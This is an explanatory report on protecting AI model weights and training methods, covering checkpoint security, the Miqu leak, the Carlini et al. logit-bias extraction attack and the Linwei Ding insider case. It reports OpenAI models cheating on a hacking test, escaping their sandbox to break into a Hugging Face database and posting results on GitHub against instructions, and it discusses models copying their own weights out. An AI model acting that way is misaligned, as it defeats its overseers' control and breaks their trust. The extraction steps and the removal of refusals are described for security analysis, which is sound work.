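A criminal group with a few rented servers could still do roughly what the Stanford team did and get a chatbot that answers questions and refuses very little. It would struggle to get a good coding agent. It might not even be able to load a trillion-parameter model, which takes up 1 to 2 terabytes and fills 13 to 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each before any training starts. The group would also have little reason to steal one, since it can now download a capable open model such as Kimi K2.5 for free. LLaMA was valuable in 2023 partly because no comparable model was available to everyone.

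A state or rival laboratory with large clusters, by contrast, has the chips and engineers to finish training a stolen base model, and may have its own training environments. A good base can also stay useful for years. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, claim that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one base model, GPT-4o. This is an outside analysis, but if it is right, a thief who took that base in 2024 could have kept improving it through several generations of products. Shah and colleagues' choice to prioritise the finished weights is therefore easier to justify when the attackers cannot finish a base model themselves.

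### Why pretraining leaves so many copies

During training, software has to save more than the weights. Most large runs use an optimiser from the Adam family, which keeps two running averages for every parameter and uses them to decide how far to adjust it next. At 4 bytes each, the averages take 8 bytes per parameter. A precise copy of the weight takes another 4, and some systems also save the 2-byte version that the chips compute with. The total is 12 to 14 bytes per parameter, or 12 to 14 terabytes for a trillion-parameter model. Running the finished model requires only the weights, which take 1 or 2 bytes each.

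The extra bulk is not much protection. The averages are needed only to resume training, and a thief who can run code near the files can drop them and round the remaining numbers before sending the files out. At a steady gigabit per second, 14 terabytes take about 31 hours to transfer and one terabyte takes a little over two.

A run of this size splits the model across thousands of accelerators, each of which writes its part, or shard, to shared storage. With 4,000 accelerators, a 14-terabyte checkpoint might consist of 4,000 shards of 3.5 gigabytes. An intruder on one training machine therefore gets very little of the model, but one with read access to the shared storage can get every checkpoint kept there. A developer that saved a checkpoint every six hours during a 47-day run and kept them all would have 188, or about 2.6 petabytes.

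Several teams need to read these files. The Olmo developers resumed training after crashes. They then ran a later stage of pretraining twice in parallel, merged the results and evaluated the candidates to choose a final checkpoint. After that, the post-training team ran each of its stages several times with different settings. All of this work requires saved weights, and at a commercial laboratory each team would give an attacker another set of accounts to compromise.

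In *CloakLM*, Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) take a more reassuring view of training. They point out that the parameters change constantly and stay within a few closely managed clusters, whereas a finished model sits unchanged for long periods on rented hardware in many places. This is a good argument about the weights in an accelerator's memory, but it does not apply to saved checkpoints, which don't change once written. A checkpoint from late in the run is nearly as useful to a thief as the final one.

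### Protecting checkpoints

A developer can encrypt each shard before it leaves the training machine and keep the keys in a separate service that releases them only to approved jobs. Someone who steals a backup or a storage administrator's password then gets unreadable files. But the training job has to decrypt a checkpoint to use it, so an intruder who controls the job can read it too. Training inside enclaves is meant to narrow this gap.

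Keeping few copies mostly means changing how other teams work. The laboratory can load a checkpoint on an internal server and let evaluators send it prompts, so they can test how it answers questions without having the file. The senators suggested Meta could have given outside researchers similar access. Post-training and merging need the weights themselves, but those jobs can read them from the central store without making a copy that someone later forgets about.

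To recover from crashes, a developer needs only the last few checkpoints. The others can be hard to delete because backup systems may have copied them. If each checkpoint is encrypted with its own key, destroying that key makes every copy of the checkpoint unreadable. Deleting all the old checkpoints would be a mistake, though, because researchers study them to understand how a model learned something, and a laboratory that discovers poisoned data needs a clean one to go back to. A reasonable compromise is to keep a small number from known points in the run, under tighter control than the working copies.

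Integrity checks matter here because every later stage builds on whatever checkpoint the software loads. The signed hashes that protect a dataset also work for checkpoints, provided the storage administrators do not have the signing key. Each machine can check its own 3.5 gigabytes in seconds before training resumes. It has to do this before loading, because some checkpoint formats can contain code that runs when a program opens the file. As with datasets, the check cannot catch poisoning that happened before the signing.

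## The Miqu leak of 2024: why post-trained weights are the most immediate target

On or about 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded a language model, miqu-1-70b, to Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing AI models. The same day, an anonymous user posted a link to it on 4chan, the forum where LLaMA had appeared the year before. LLaMA was a base model, which people had to post-train before it would reliably follow instructions. Miqu was already post-trained, so anyone who downloaded the files could start asking it questions straight away.

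The upload page had instructions to write prompts in the same format as for the models of Mistral, an AI company in Paris. According to VentureBeat, some people guessed that the name stood for "Mistral quantized", and others suspected that Mistral had leaked the model itself, since it often released models without announcement. On X on 31 January (TechBriefly, 2024), Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, instead blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers". He said it was an old model that Mistral had made by retraining Meta's Llama 2 so that the company could start working quickly with a few selected customers.

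### A copy the customer already had

Mensch also said that the leaked version was quantised and watermarked. Quantising a model means storing each weight with fewer bits, which shrinks the file but makes the weights slightly less exact. The upload page, miqudev's *miqu-1-70b*, lists three versions of 25.5, 41.4 and 48.8 gigabytes, each a single file. At the usual 2 bytes per weight, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes, so the largest version is about a third of the usual size, or roughly 5.6 bits per weight. The middle version would fit on two gaming graphics cards with 24 gigabytes of memory each.

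A watermark is a hidden mark in a model's weights or answers that lets the owner recognise a copy. If every customer's copy has a different mark, the owner can also tell whose copy leaked. Mensch did not explain how Mistral's watermark worked or whether the company used it to identify the customer, but Mistral knew the source within about three days. A watermark may discourage an employee who expects to be caught, but it doesn't stop people from using the files once they are public.

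Mistral did not try to get the files taken down. Mensch instead suggested an edit, titled "Might consider attribution", to the page of the leaker, miqudev. The files were still there about a year later, and by then other people had built on them. A user called 152334H had converted the weights into an unquantised format, which could not restore the precision lost in rounding but let people modify the model with ordinary tools. Someone then used a merging tool to make a larger model, *miqu 1 103b GGUF*, from that copy. Its page warns, apparently as a joke (the next line begins "But seriously"), that nobody should use the model because it contains leaked weights.

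The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that early community tests put the leaked model level with or above Mixtral, Mistral's strongest open model at the time. On one benchmark, it beat every language model except GPT-4. Enthusiasts ran these tests quickly and without proper controls, but they needed no research of their own to get a model that performed this well.

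The customer's employee had a finished model because Mistral gives its customers finished models, so nobody had to break into Mistral. The employee could not have leaked a pretraining checkpoint, because the customer never received one. The case is therefore good evidence about which assets are most exposed, but much weaker evidence about what a spy would choose, since this leaker probably had only one model to take and Mistral had stopped treating it as valuable.

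### Why finished weights come first

The case for putting post-trained weights first has four steps, and some of them are stronger than others.

A thief can use a finished model straight away. A base model first needs post-training, and an insight is no use until someone trains a model with it.

The finished model is also compact. The version served to customers leaves out the extra data that makes a training checkpoint larger, and its owner has often already quantised it to save money on hardware.

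The number of complete copies matters more. When 4,000 accelerators share a model during training, a machine with eight of them holds only 1/500 of it. Once the model is finished, the developer might serve it from 10,000 accelerators, with a complete copy on each eight-accelerator machine. An intruder who fully controls any one of those 1,250 machines can reach every weight. Unlike a training cluster, these machines have to accept requests from the public, so outsiders may be able to reach a flaw in the serving software.

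Some copies of the weights may also leave the developer's own buildings. Companies with sensitive documents sometimes want to run a model on their own machines, and a developer that agrees has to trust the customer's staff and security as well as its own. If the customer instead uses the model through the narrow interface that Shah and colleagues recommend, it never holds the file, so its employees cannot post it on 4chan.

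Finally, a thief escapes the developer's safeguards. A thief who runs the model on their own hardware can leave out the classifiers that screen questions and answers, and has no account for the developer to close. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that people who hold a model's weights can also remove the refusals its developer trained into it. Shah and colleagues therefore list stealing the weights as one of three ways to reach a model's dangerous capabilities, alongside misusing the ordinary API and misusing a fine-tuning API.

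A developer could limit this last danger by keeping the model from ever learning the dangerous material. Shah and colleagues set a demanding standard, under which restoring a capability should take about as many resources as creating it in a model that never had it. Filtering the training data is the most direct approach, but classifying every item as harmful or harmless is expensive and leaves errors. Other methods try to remove knowledge from a model after training. Researchers disagree about whether these methods remove the knowledge or only make it harder to reach. Making it harder to reach would do little to stop a thief who had the weights and plenty of time.

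Only two of the four steps clearly favour finished weights over pretrained ones. Finished weights are ready to use, and copies of them exist in more exposed places. Being ready to use matters much less to a rival laboratory that can do its own post-training, but the exposed copies help every attacker. On the other two steps, a base model's weights take up the same space once the thief has dropped the extra training data, and a base model has few trained-in refusals to remove.

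### What it takes to run a stolen model

Stolen weights are "ready to use" only if the thief has enough hardware. To run at a useful speed, a model's weights have to fit in the fast memory attached to the accelerators. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. A common type of server has eight accelerators with 141 gigabytes of memory each, for a total of 1,128 gigabytes. The model therefore fits on one such server, which cloud companies rent out by the hour.

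The same calculation gives quite different results for other model sizes. HaystackID reports that Moonshot AI's developer documentation lists its open model Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion parameters. The main American laboratories do not usually publish the sizes of their best models, so Kimi K3 is a useful example of how large a leading model can be.

| Model and storage per weight | Memory for the weights | Fewest 141 GB accelerators | Eight-accelerator servers |
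|---|---|---|---|
| Miqu, largest leaked file | 48.8 GB | 1 | Part of one |
| 1 trillion parameters, half a byte | 500 GB | 4 | Half of one |
| 1 trillion parameters, 1 byte | 1,000 GB | 8 | 1 |
| 1 trillion parameters, 2 bytes | 2,000 GB | 15 | 2 |
| Kimi K3, half a byte | 1,400 GB | 10 | 2 |
| Kimi K3, 1 byte | 2,800 GB | 20 | 3 |

The table covers only the weights. A running model also needs memory for the conversation, because it stores intermediate results for each token it has read to avoid recomputing them. The one-server example leaves 128 gigabytes for this and for the software. If each token needed 100 kilobytes, an assumed figure that varies widely between designs, the server could hold at most 1.28 million tokens at once, or about 12 conversations of 100,000 tokens each. One person or a small team could work with that, but a thief who wanted to sell access to thousands of people,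 or to run thousands of copies as automated hackers, would need many more servers.

The example also leaves out the software needed to run the model. A thief who takes only the weights has to write a program that combines them in the right order. This may be quick for a conventional design, since RAND thinks a thief may be able to infer the architecture from the structure of the weights. An unusual design could take an expert some time. However, a patient thief could get by with less hardware than the table lists by keeping part of the model in ordinary memory, which is cheaper but much slower.

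So a criminal group with a moderate budget could afford the hardware to run a stolen model of this size, though the hardware would limit how much the group could do with it. A state could easily afford a single server, and its use of the model would be limited by how many servers it could devote to it.

### When methods are worth more than a model

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues claim that some insights are, in certain respects, worth more than any single model, which seems to count against treating post-trained weights as the most immediate target. Their claim depends partly on how fast methods improve. They cite an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a model that took $100 million of computing to train would take $12.5 million to match two years later, even if chips got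 no cheaper. Stolen weights lose value at the same speed, while a thief who keeps learning the owner's new methods can apply them to every model it trains.

Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a kind of post-training in which raters compare pairs of answers. Someone who had stolen the technique before its inventors published it would have had no model to run, but could have used it to make every later language model more useful, and the advantage would have grown with each one.

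Insights go out of date too. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some give an advantage for only a few weeks before another group discovers the same thing, while others stay valuable for years. A thief may not know which kind they have taken. The same researchers mention in a footnote that access to a model's weights can reveal some of the innovations that went into it, so a thief who takes the weights may not have to choose between weights and insights.

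Their argument is compatible with Google DeepMind's claim if "most immediate" means how soon a thief benefits. If it means how easy the theft is, the claim is doubtful, because RAND's experts considered it highly feasible for every class of attacker to get an insight from people, for example through casual conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave each laboratory to set its own priorities. Their example is a developer that protects its weights to SL4 but its insights only to the second level of a parallel scale, because it expects attackers to target the weights.

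### A lead of a few months

Anyone can legally download models that are not far behind the best closed ones, so a thief gains less from stealing a closed model. In early 2025, *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, cited experts who put Chinese AI seven to ten months behind American AI. That estimate is old and covers Chinese capabilities in general, but many of the strongest open models are Chinese, and later evidence also suggests a small gap. Moonshot, which published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, says the model trails the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI overall but beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch. In a joint report in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) described Chinese open-weight models as near the frontier, though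 it did not estimate the gap in months.

Such a gap limits how long stolen weights stay valuable. If an open model catches up with a closed one eight months after the closed one's release, a thief who takes the weights four months after release and needs a month to get the model running has three months before anyone can download something equally good. Miqu's lead was even shorter. Mistral finished pretraining Miqu in September 2023, about four months before the leak, and by January the comparable Mixtral was already free.

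An open model is enough for scammers, but three months can be a long time if the stolen model is the first that can find serious flaws in widely used software. Shah and colleagues suggest that developers use AI to patch vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure before attackers have similarly capable tools. A theft in those months would give attackers the tool before the patches were ready. The calculation also applies only to a single theft, because an intruder who stays inside a laboratory's network can take the next model when the first goes out of date.

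The gap may depend on how well laboratories protect their models. The committee says that much of the apparent progress of Chinese developers comes from capabilities extracted from American models, mainly by copying their answers. If that is true and American companies stop this, open models would fall further behind and stolen weights would stay valuable for longer. The contribution of copying is disputed, though, and the committee has political reasons to stress it.

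### The versions that customers never see

The Cipher Brief's article argues that the greatest danger to American interests is the theft of internal models, both future products in testing and specialised systems that help with AI research. The calculation about open models supports this. If a thief takes a model two months before its release and again needs a month to get it running, the lead is nine months instead of three. Outsiders, including governments, would also know little about the stolen model's abilities.

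Laboratories also keep versions with fewer safeguards. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* explains that researchers often evaluate "helpful-only" variants, which lack the public model's guardrails, to see what a model can do when it does not refuse. OpenAI was using versions like this in July 2026, when it disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol without guardrails and a more capable unreleased model had cheated on a test of hacking ability. The models escaped their isolated environment and broke into a database at Hugging Face, which had hosted the Miqu files.

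A helpful-only version of a model is probably worth only a little more to a thief than the public version, because the thief could remove the public version's refusals anyway. The model's abilities and age matter more, so a thief would usually gain more from an unreleased model that refuses many requests than from an older one that refuses nothing.

Internal models should be harder to reach from outside the company, because they run on fewer machines than a public product, the public can't query them, and early-access customers have no copy until the developer shares one. But many employees may use them. Transformer reports that Claude writes more than 80 percent of Anthropic's internal code. Engineers need only an interface, not the weights, but someone who can send an internal model unrestricted requests may be able to do serious damage without stealing anything.

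Some researchers also worry that a capable model could copy its own weights to a server outside the company. The July disclosures make this easier to imagine. In a separate incident, the unreleased OpenAI model ignored an instruction to keep its benchmark results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub. Posting a few results is far easier than moving a terabyte of weights, and Transformer does not report that any weights left. Limits on how much data can leave a network would slow both a model and a human thief. But RAND's five classes of attacker all describe people, and a laboratory that plans only for human attackers may give its own models more access than it would give a new employee.

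Helpful-only variants and unreleased products are usually post-trained models too, so the concern about internal versions affects which post-trained weights deserve the strictest protection but barely changes the overall case for protecting them. A laboratory has its priorities backwards if it guards its public model carefully but lets researchers keep copies of the next one on poorly monitored machines.

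### How many thefts there have been

Few people outside the laboratories know whether any of this has happened to a leading model. Reuters journalist Alper writes in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* that only a few cases of malicious actors stealing weights are publicly known. But OpenAI and Anthropic have reported many cases of Chinese companies training models on the answers of American ones.

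Spies may be interested in model weights even though few thefts are publicly known. The public knows about LLaMA and Miqu because somebody posted the files for download, which an intelligence service would have no reason to do. A company may never discover a theft, and if it does, it has commercial reasons to keep quiet. Thefts may also be rare because attackers have found it easier to copy a model's answers or use open models. Defences that would stop a determined state are unlikely to be the reason. In December 2026, Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* relayed a Financial Times report, which Reuters could not verify, that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3.

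Former officials expect attempts at theft. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) reports that, at a House Intelligence Committee hearing on 21 July, they argued that American agencies had not kept pace with Chinese efforts to steal technology and should devote more resources to protecting AI companies. They were speaking about espionage in general, and the article does not report them mentioning a particular stolen model.

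In April 2026, Senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks sent identical letters to nine AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, with nine questions to answer by 20 May. The senators asked whether the companies could prevent Chinese actors from stealing their models and whether they had policies for telling the government about security threats (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). Much of the letter concerned staff. Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026) quotes a question about how many Chinese nationals had privileged access to "weights or weight-adjacent assets", and how that number had changed. A count by nationality would be a poor measure of insider risk, and it would not have covered the person who leaked Miqu, because that person worked for a customer.

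Ro Khanna, who represents Silicon Valley and is the senior Democrat on the House's select committee on China, asked about theft more directly in letters dated 30 September to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He requested data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to gain illegal access to their weights, and asked what security measures they had against such access. Khanna wrote that a theft by China could wipe out the American lead in AI, and that a theft by a hostile non-state group could endanger all of humanity. The companies and the Chinese embassy did not immediately respond to Alper.

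His second warning fits the evidence better than his first. A single stolen model would give China a few months' advantage over what its own developers can already build or download, and China would still need the chips to run the model widely. A small group with no laboratory of its own would gain abilities it could not have developed itself, and could use them without the safeguards. Khanna's question about attempts could be especially useful, because a company can count the break-ins it has blocked but not a theft it never noticed. If the blocked attempts were aimed mostly at serving machines, or mostly at researchers' laptops, laboratories would have better evidence about which assets attackers want first.

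## Architecture and training methods: extraction through an API and theft by an insider

Some attackers care more about how a laboratory built its model than about running it. Limits on moving large files do little to protect the design and training methods, which take up far less space than the weights. In 2024, researchers worked out part of the design of several OpenAI models by sending ordinary paid requests to the company's API. The same year, prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with copying confidential documents about the company's AI data centres, which he could access through his job.

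### What a model's scores give away

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 omits the model's architecture and size, and Google withheld the same details about PaLM 2. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and three universities asked how much of this information a customer could discover through the API.

They looked at the last step before the model produces a token. By then the model has turned the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden vector. The length of this list, h, is the model's width, or hidden dimension, and is the same for every prompt. The model multiplies the hidden vector by a fixed matrix, W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. For a prompt p with hidden vector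 g(p), the scores are W × g(p).

The vocabulary is much larger than h. The LLaMA models have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and widths between 4,096 and 8,192. A LLaMA model computes 32,000 scores from a few thousand numbers, so the scores cannot all vary independently, and the attack measures how many of them can.

### A toy model with five words

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of only five words and a hidden vector of two numbers, so h = 2. Each word's row in W also has two numbers. To score a word, the model multiplies the first number in that word's row by the first number in the hidden vector, does the same with the second numbers, and adds the two products.

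| Word | Row of W | Prompt A, hidden vector (2, 1) | Prompt B, hidden vector (1, 3) | Prompt C, hidden vector (0, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| dog | (0, 1) | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| sat | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| ran | (2, 1) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| the | (1, −1) | 1 | −2 | −5 |

The attacker sees only the scores, but can work out from them that each score for prompt C is twice the score for prompt B minus the score for prompt A. For "dog", that is 2 × 3 − 1 = 5. The column of scores for any further prompt would also be a multiple of A's column plus a multiple of B's, because two numbers determine every score in a column.

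The rank of a table is the largest number of columns you can choose so that none is a mixture of the others. In this example it is 2. In general, the table of scores equals W multiplied by a table of hidden vectors. Neither of these can have a rank above h, so the table of scores can't either. Once the attacker has sent more than h varied prompts, its rank will almost certainly be exactly h.

Real APIs round their numbers, so no column is an exact mixture of the others. The attacker therefore computes the table's singular values, which measure how far the columns spread out along a series of perpendicular directions. The toy table's singular values are about 13.2, 4.5 and 0, and rounding might turn the 0 into about 0.01. The attacker looks for the steepest drop from one value to the next. The first drop is by a factor of about 3 and the second by a factor of about 450, so the third value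 is due to rounding and h is 2.

Carlini and colleagues first tried this on open models, whose widths are public. For Pythia-1.4B, which has a width of 2,048, the number of sizeable singular values grew with each new prompt until it levelled off at about 2,048. The method found the width to within one for five of the six models. For GPT-2 Small it gave 757 instead of the official 768, and the researchers found that this model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

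The singular value calculation also recovers W, but multiplied by an unknown matrix with h rows and h columns. In the toy model, for example, doubling the first number in every row of W and halving the first number in every hidden vector leaves all the scores unchanged, so an attacker who sees only scores cannot tell the two versions of the model apart.

### Getting the scores out of OpenAI's API

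No commercial API that the researchers knew of returned the full list of scores. But OpenAI's API returned the log probabilities of the five most likely tokens. It also let customers make the model favour or avoid certain words by adding a number between −100 and 100, called a logit bias, to the scores of up to 300 tokens. An attacker could combine the two features to find the score of any token.

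Suppose the most likely token has a score of 9 and "zebra" has a score of 1, too low to appear in the top five. The attacker adds 20 to the score of "zebra", which raises it to 21 and puts it at the top. A token's log probability is its score minus an amount that is the same for every token in that response, so the difference between the two log probabilities shows that "zebra" is now 12 ahead. Subtracting the added 20 shows that it was originally 8 behind. Each request shows five tokens, so the attacker can compare four new ones with the reference token.

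To find the width, h, the attacker needs slightly more than h scores for each of slightly more than h prompts. With a width of 2,048 and four scores per request, that is a little over a million requests. The researchers report using fewer than 4 million for OpenAI's babbage model, for $2. Recovering the whole layer takes about ten times as many requests, because it requires a score for every token in the vocabulary.

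| OpenAI model | Width | Cost to find the width | Cost to recover the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI approved these tests in advance and confirmed that all five widths were correct. At its request, the researchers did not publish the widths of the two GPT-3.5 models. They recovered the full layer only for ada and babbage. After adjusting for the unknown matrix, they found that their copy was nearly identical to the original, and they then deleted the data.

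### One layer out of many

This layer is a small part of a model. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, it has about 131 million weights (32,000 × 4,096), just under 2 percent of the total. In the 65-billion-parameter version, the share is about 0.4 percent. The researchers saw no obvious way to reach the layers below, because the method cannot undo the nonlinear steps in them. They also found no immediate practical use for the recovered layer.

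The width is more informative because wider models usually have more parameters, so a competitor who knows it can better estimate the whole model's size and running cost. This is useful commercial information, and it costs a few hundred dollars to extract. But knowing the width is still very far from having a model, and a competitor who wants similar abilities would do better to train on the original model's answers.

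Later theoretical work studies what queries can reveal in principle. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) examines whether an efficient algorithm could steal a hidden Markov model, an early kind of language model that moves between hidden states, each with its own probabilities for producing words. It also covers a broader class of low-rank models. A hidden Markov model is much simpler than a modern network with many nonlinear layers, so progress on this question would not by itself let anyone extract the rest of GPT-4.

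### What the providers changed

Before publishing, Carlini and colleagues told every affected company they knew of. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. The paper does not describe these changes in detail, but it lists the possible defenses.

A provider could remove logit bias, but some customers rely on it to control what the model writes. It could instead let customers ban certain tokens without letting them raise or lower a token's score by a chosen amount. It could also refuse any request that both uses logit bias and asks for log probabilities, which would make the attack about ten times more expensive but would not stop it. Without log probabilities, an attacker can still find how far a token's score is behind the top token's by raising its bias little by little until the model chooses it.

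A more unusual defence makes the model look wider than it is. The provider adds extra columns to W and feeds them random noise that is too weak to change the model's answers much. The researchers used this to make GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions, appear to have 1,024.

Finlayson and colleagues independently found the same weakness at about the same time, so a criminal could probably have found it too. Each of the two features was useful and looked harmless by itself. Providers can fix a problem like this fairly easily by changing the API once they notice it, but they have no comparable fix for an employee who needs confidential documents to do his job.

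### Two thousand pages from Google's data centres

Google hired Linwei Ding as a software engineer in 2019. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded them to his own computer.

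The documents described the machines on which Google trains and runs its models. They covered the design of Google's own AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units, and of its systems built from graphics chips. They also covered the software that lets the chips communicate, the software that makes thousands of them work as one supercomputer, and a custom network card called SmartNIC. The department does not list any model weights among the stolen material.

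During this period Ding was also working with two Chinese companies without telling Google. Around June 2022 he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of an early-stage company, which Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* names as Rongshu. In 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan, and told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. A Zhisuan document from November 2023 mentioned experience with Google's platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

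Prosecutors also said that while Ding was in China, an intern used his Google badge several times to make it look as if Ding was working from his office.

Ding's lawyers disputed his purpose in copying the documents much more than the copying itself. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026) reports that they argued he never used the documents, passed them on or tried to sell them. They also argued that the documents were not trade secrets.

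### Theft, but not espionage

In March 2024 a grand jury indicted Ding on four counts of stealing trade secrets, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. A new indictment in February 2025 divided the material into seven categories. Each category led to one count of theft and one of economic espionage, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of Chinese economic espionage charges*. In January 2026, after an 11-day trial, a jury in San Francisco convicted him on all 14 counts.

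On 20 August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, overturned Ding's seven espionage convictions and acquitted him on those counts. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), the judge saw no sign that Ding's colleagues in China belonged to the government or that Ding meant to give it the secrets. The evidence suggested only that by late 2023 Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government". The copying at issue had ended months earlier. Prosecutors had relied partly on Ding's application to a government talent programme in Shanghai, which he also made in late 2023.

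On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison for the seven thefts. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the standard range was zero to six months and that the judge thought this too low for what Ding had done. Ding also received two years of supervised release and must pay more than $189,000, which *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) describes as restitution.

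Chhabria's descriptions of the theft seem to conflict. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the words "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" from his August ruling, but at the sentencing he called the theft systematic and brazen. This may be because Ding copied files persistently but made little progress in using them.

The Justice Department is appealing the acquittal, according to the Associated Press's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four other Chinese companies, including MiraclePlus, a start-up programme that the department says gave Zhisuan seed money. MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan,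 according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*.

The same article says that Zhisuan developed a software platform to help train AI models, but this doesn't establish that the platform used Google's designs. A recipient would also need thousands of AI chips to use software that coordinates that many. The case is good evidence that an engineer can take a laboratory's methods home, but much weaker evidence of how much those methods help whoever receives them.

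### Why an alarm for large transfers would not have helped

Two thousand pages of plain text come to roughly 6 megabytes. At a gigabit per second, they would take about a twentieth of a second to send, while a terabyte of weights would take more than two hours. Diagrams would make the files larger, but Ding took them over about a year, averaging around six pages a day. His transfers would not have triggered the limits on outgoing data that protect a weight file.

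Rules about where files can go would have had a better chance. A company can block uploads from work machines to any personal account, including accounts on its own cloud service. It can also compare badge records with travel and login records to flag an employee whose badge is used at an office in California while his laptop connects from China. Checking devices when employees resign would have been too late here, because the documents had already been in Ding's personal account for months.

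None of these measures would stop someone who remembers what they have read. Ding copied documents because 2,000 pages of technical detail are hard to memorize. But a model's width is a single number, which an engineer will still remember after changing jobs.

### What counts as an algorithmic insight

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote their July 2026 report on algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that improve AI systems, for this mixture of documents, code and memory. They sort insights by the stage at which a developer uses them:

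- **Pretraining and training-time insights** include new network designs such as the transformer, better training algorithms, discoveries about how performance grows with scale, and new ways of cleaning data.
- **Post-training insights** improve an existing base model, often cheaply. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is one example, and another is fine-tuning that adjusts only a small part of the network.
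- **Inference and deployment insights** make a finished model cheaper to run or better at its work. They include storing weights with fewer bits, and software around the model that helps it break a task into steps.

Post-training and inference methods may matter most for misuse by small groups. A better fine-tuning method or prompting technique could help a few people get much more out of a free model, whereas a new pretraining method is useless to anyone without a very large cluster.

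The width that Carlini's team found fits the definition because it is a detail of a pretraining design. Ding's documents are a less clear fit because the definition excludes computing hardware itself. The software that coordinates Google's chips probably qualifies because it makes training and serving more efficient, but the design of a network card may not. This distinction would not matter to an intruder, so a laboratory that protects its training code should also protect the documents describing the machines that code runs on.

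### Size, access, medium and observability

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues name four properties that determine how exposed an insight is. Size is how much someone has to take to have the insight. Access is how many people inside the company need it for their work. Medium is where it exists, such as code, slides or somebody's head. Observability is how much an outsider can infer from the product.

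Applied to the two cases, and to a new idea for a network layer that a laboratory has not yet published, they give very different profiles:

| Property | A model's width | Google's data centre documents | An unpublished idea for a layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | One number | More than 2,000 pages | A few lines of pseudocode |
| Access | People who work on the model's code or weights | Engineers who build and run the data centres | The researchers testing it, and later everyone who trains with it |
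| Medium | Weights, configuration files, memory | Mostly documents | Code, notes, conversations, memory |
| Observability | High while the API exposed scores | Low | Probably low |

The insight's appeal to a thief also depends on how easily it transfers to other models and how long it stays ahead of what competitors know.

An unpublished idea can be both very valuable and easy to steal. The report's example is the attention mechanism, on which almost all large language models now depend, and which is simple enough that someone could have revealed it at a party. The experts saw no strong connection between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect, so a laboratory cannot assume that its most important secrets are too detailed to pass on in conversation.

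The same insight can exist as code, documents and memories, so encrypting a code repository protects only one form of it. The report therefore describes protection for the whole organisation rather than a separate defence for each kind of insight.

### Forty-four ways to learn a secret

RAND held a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 to find out how attackers might obtain insights. Ten experts attended and ten more contributed separately. The researchers combined the experts' answers with a review of the literature and earlier cases, and listed 44 attack vectors.

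| Category | Vectors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 3 | Attacking software that nobody has updated |
| Compromising credentials | 3 | Using a password or key left exposed |
| Undermining access control | 2 | Stealing the secret on which a login system depends |
| Bypassing access control | 2 | Finding a less secure copy |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Getting restricted code from a coding assistant |
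| Human intelligence | 7 | Drawing a researcher into conversation |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 9 | Reading a screen from its reflection |
| Physical access | 9 | Looking over someone's shoulder |
| Suppliers | 4 | Planting code in an open-source package |

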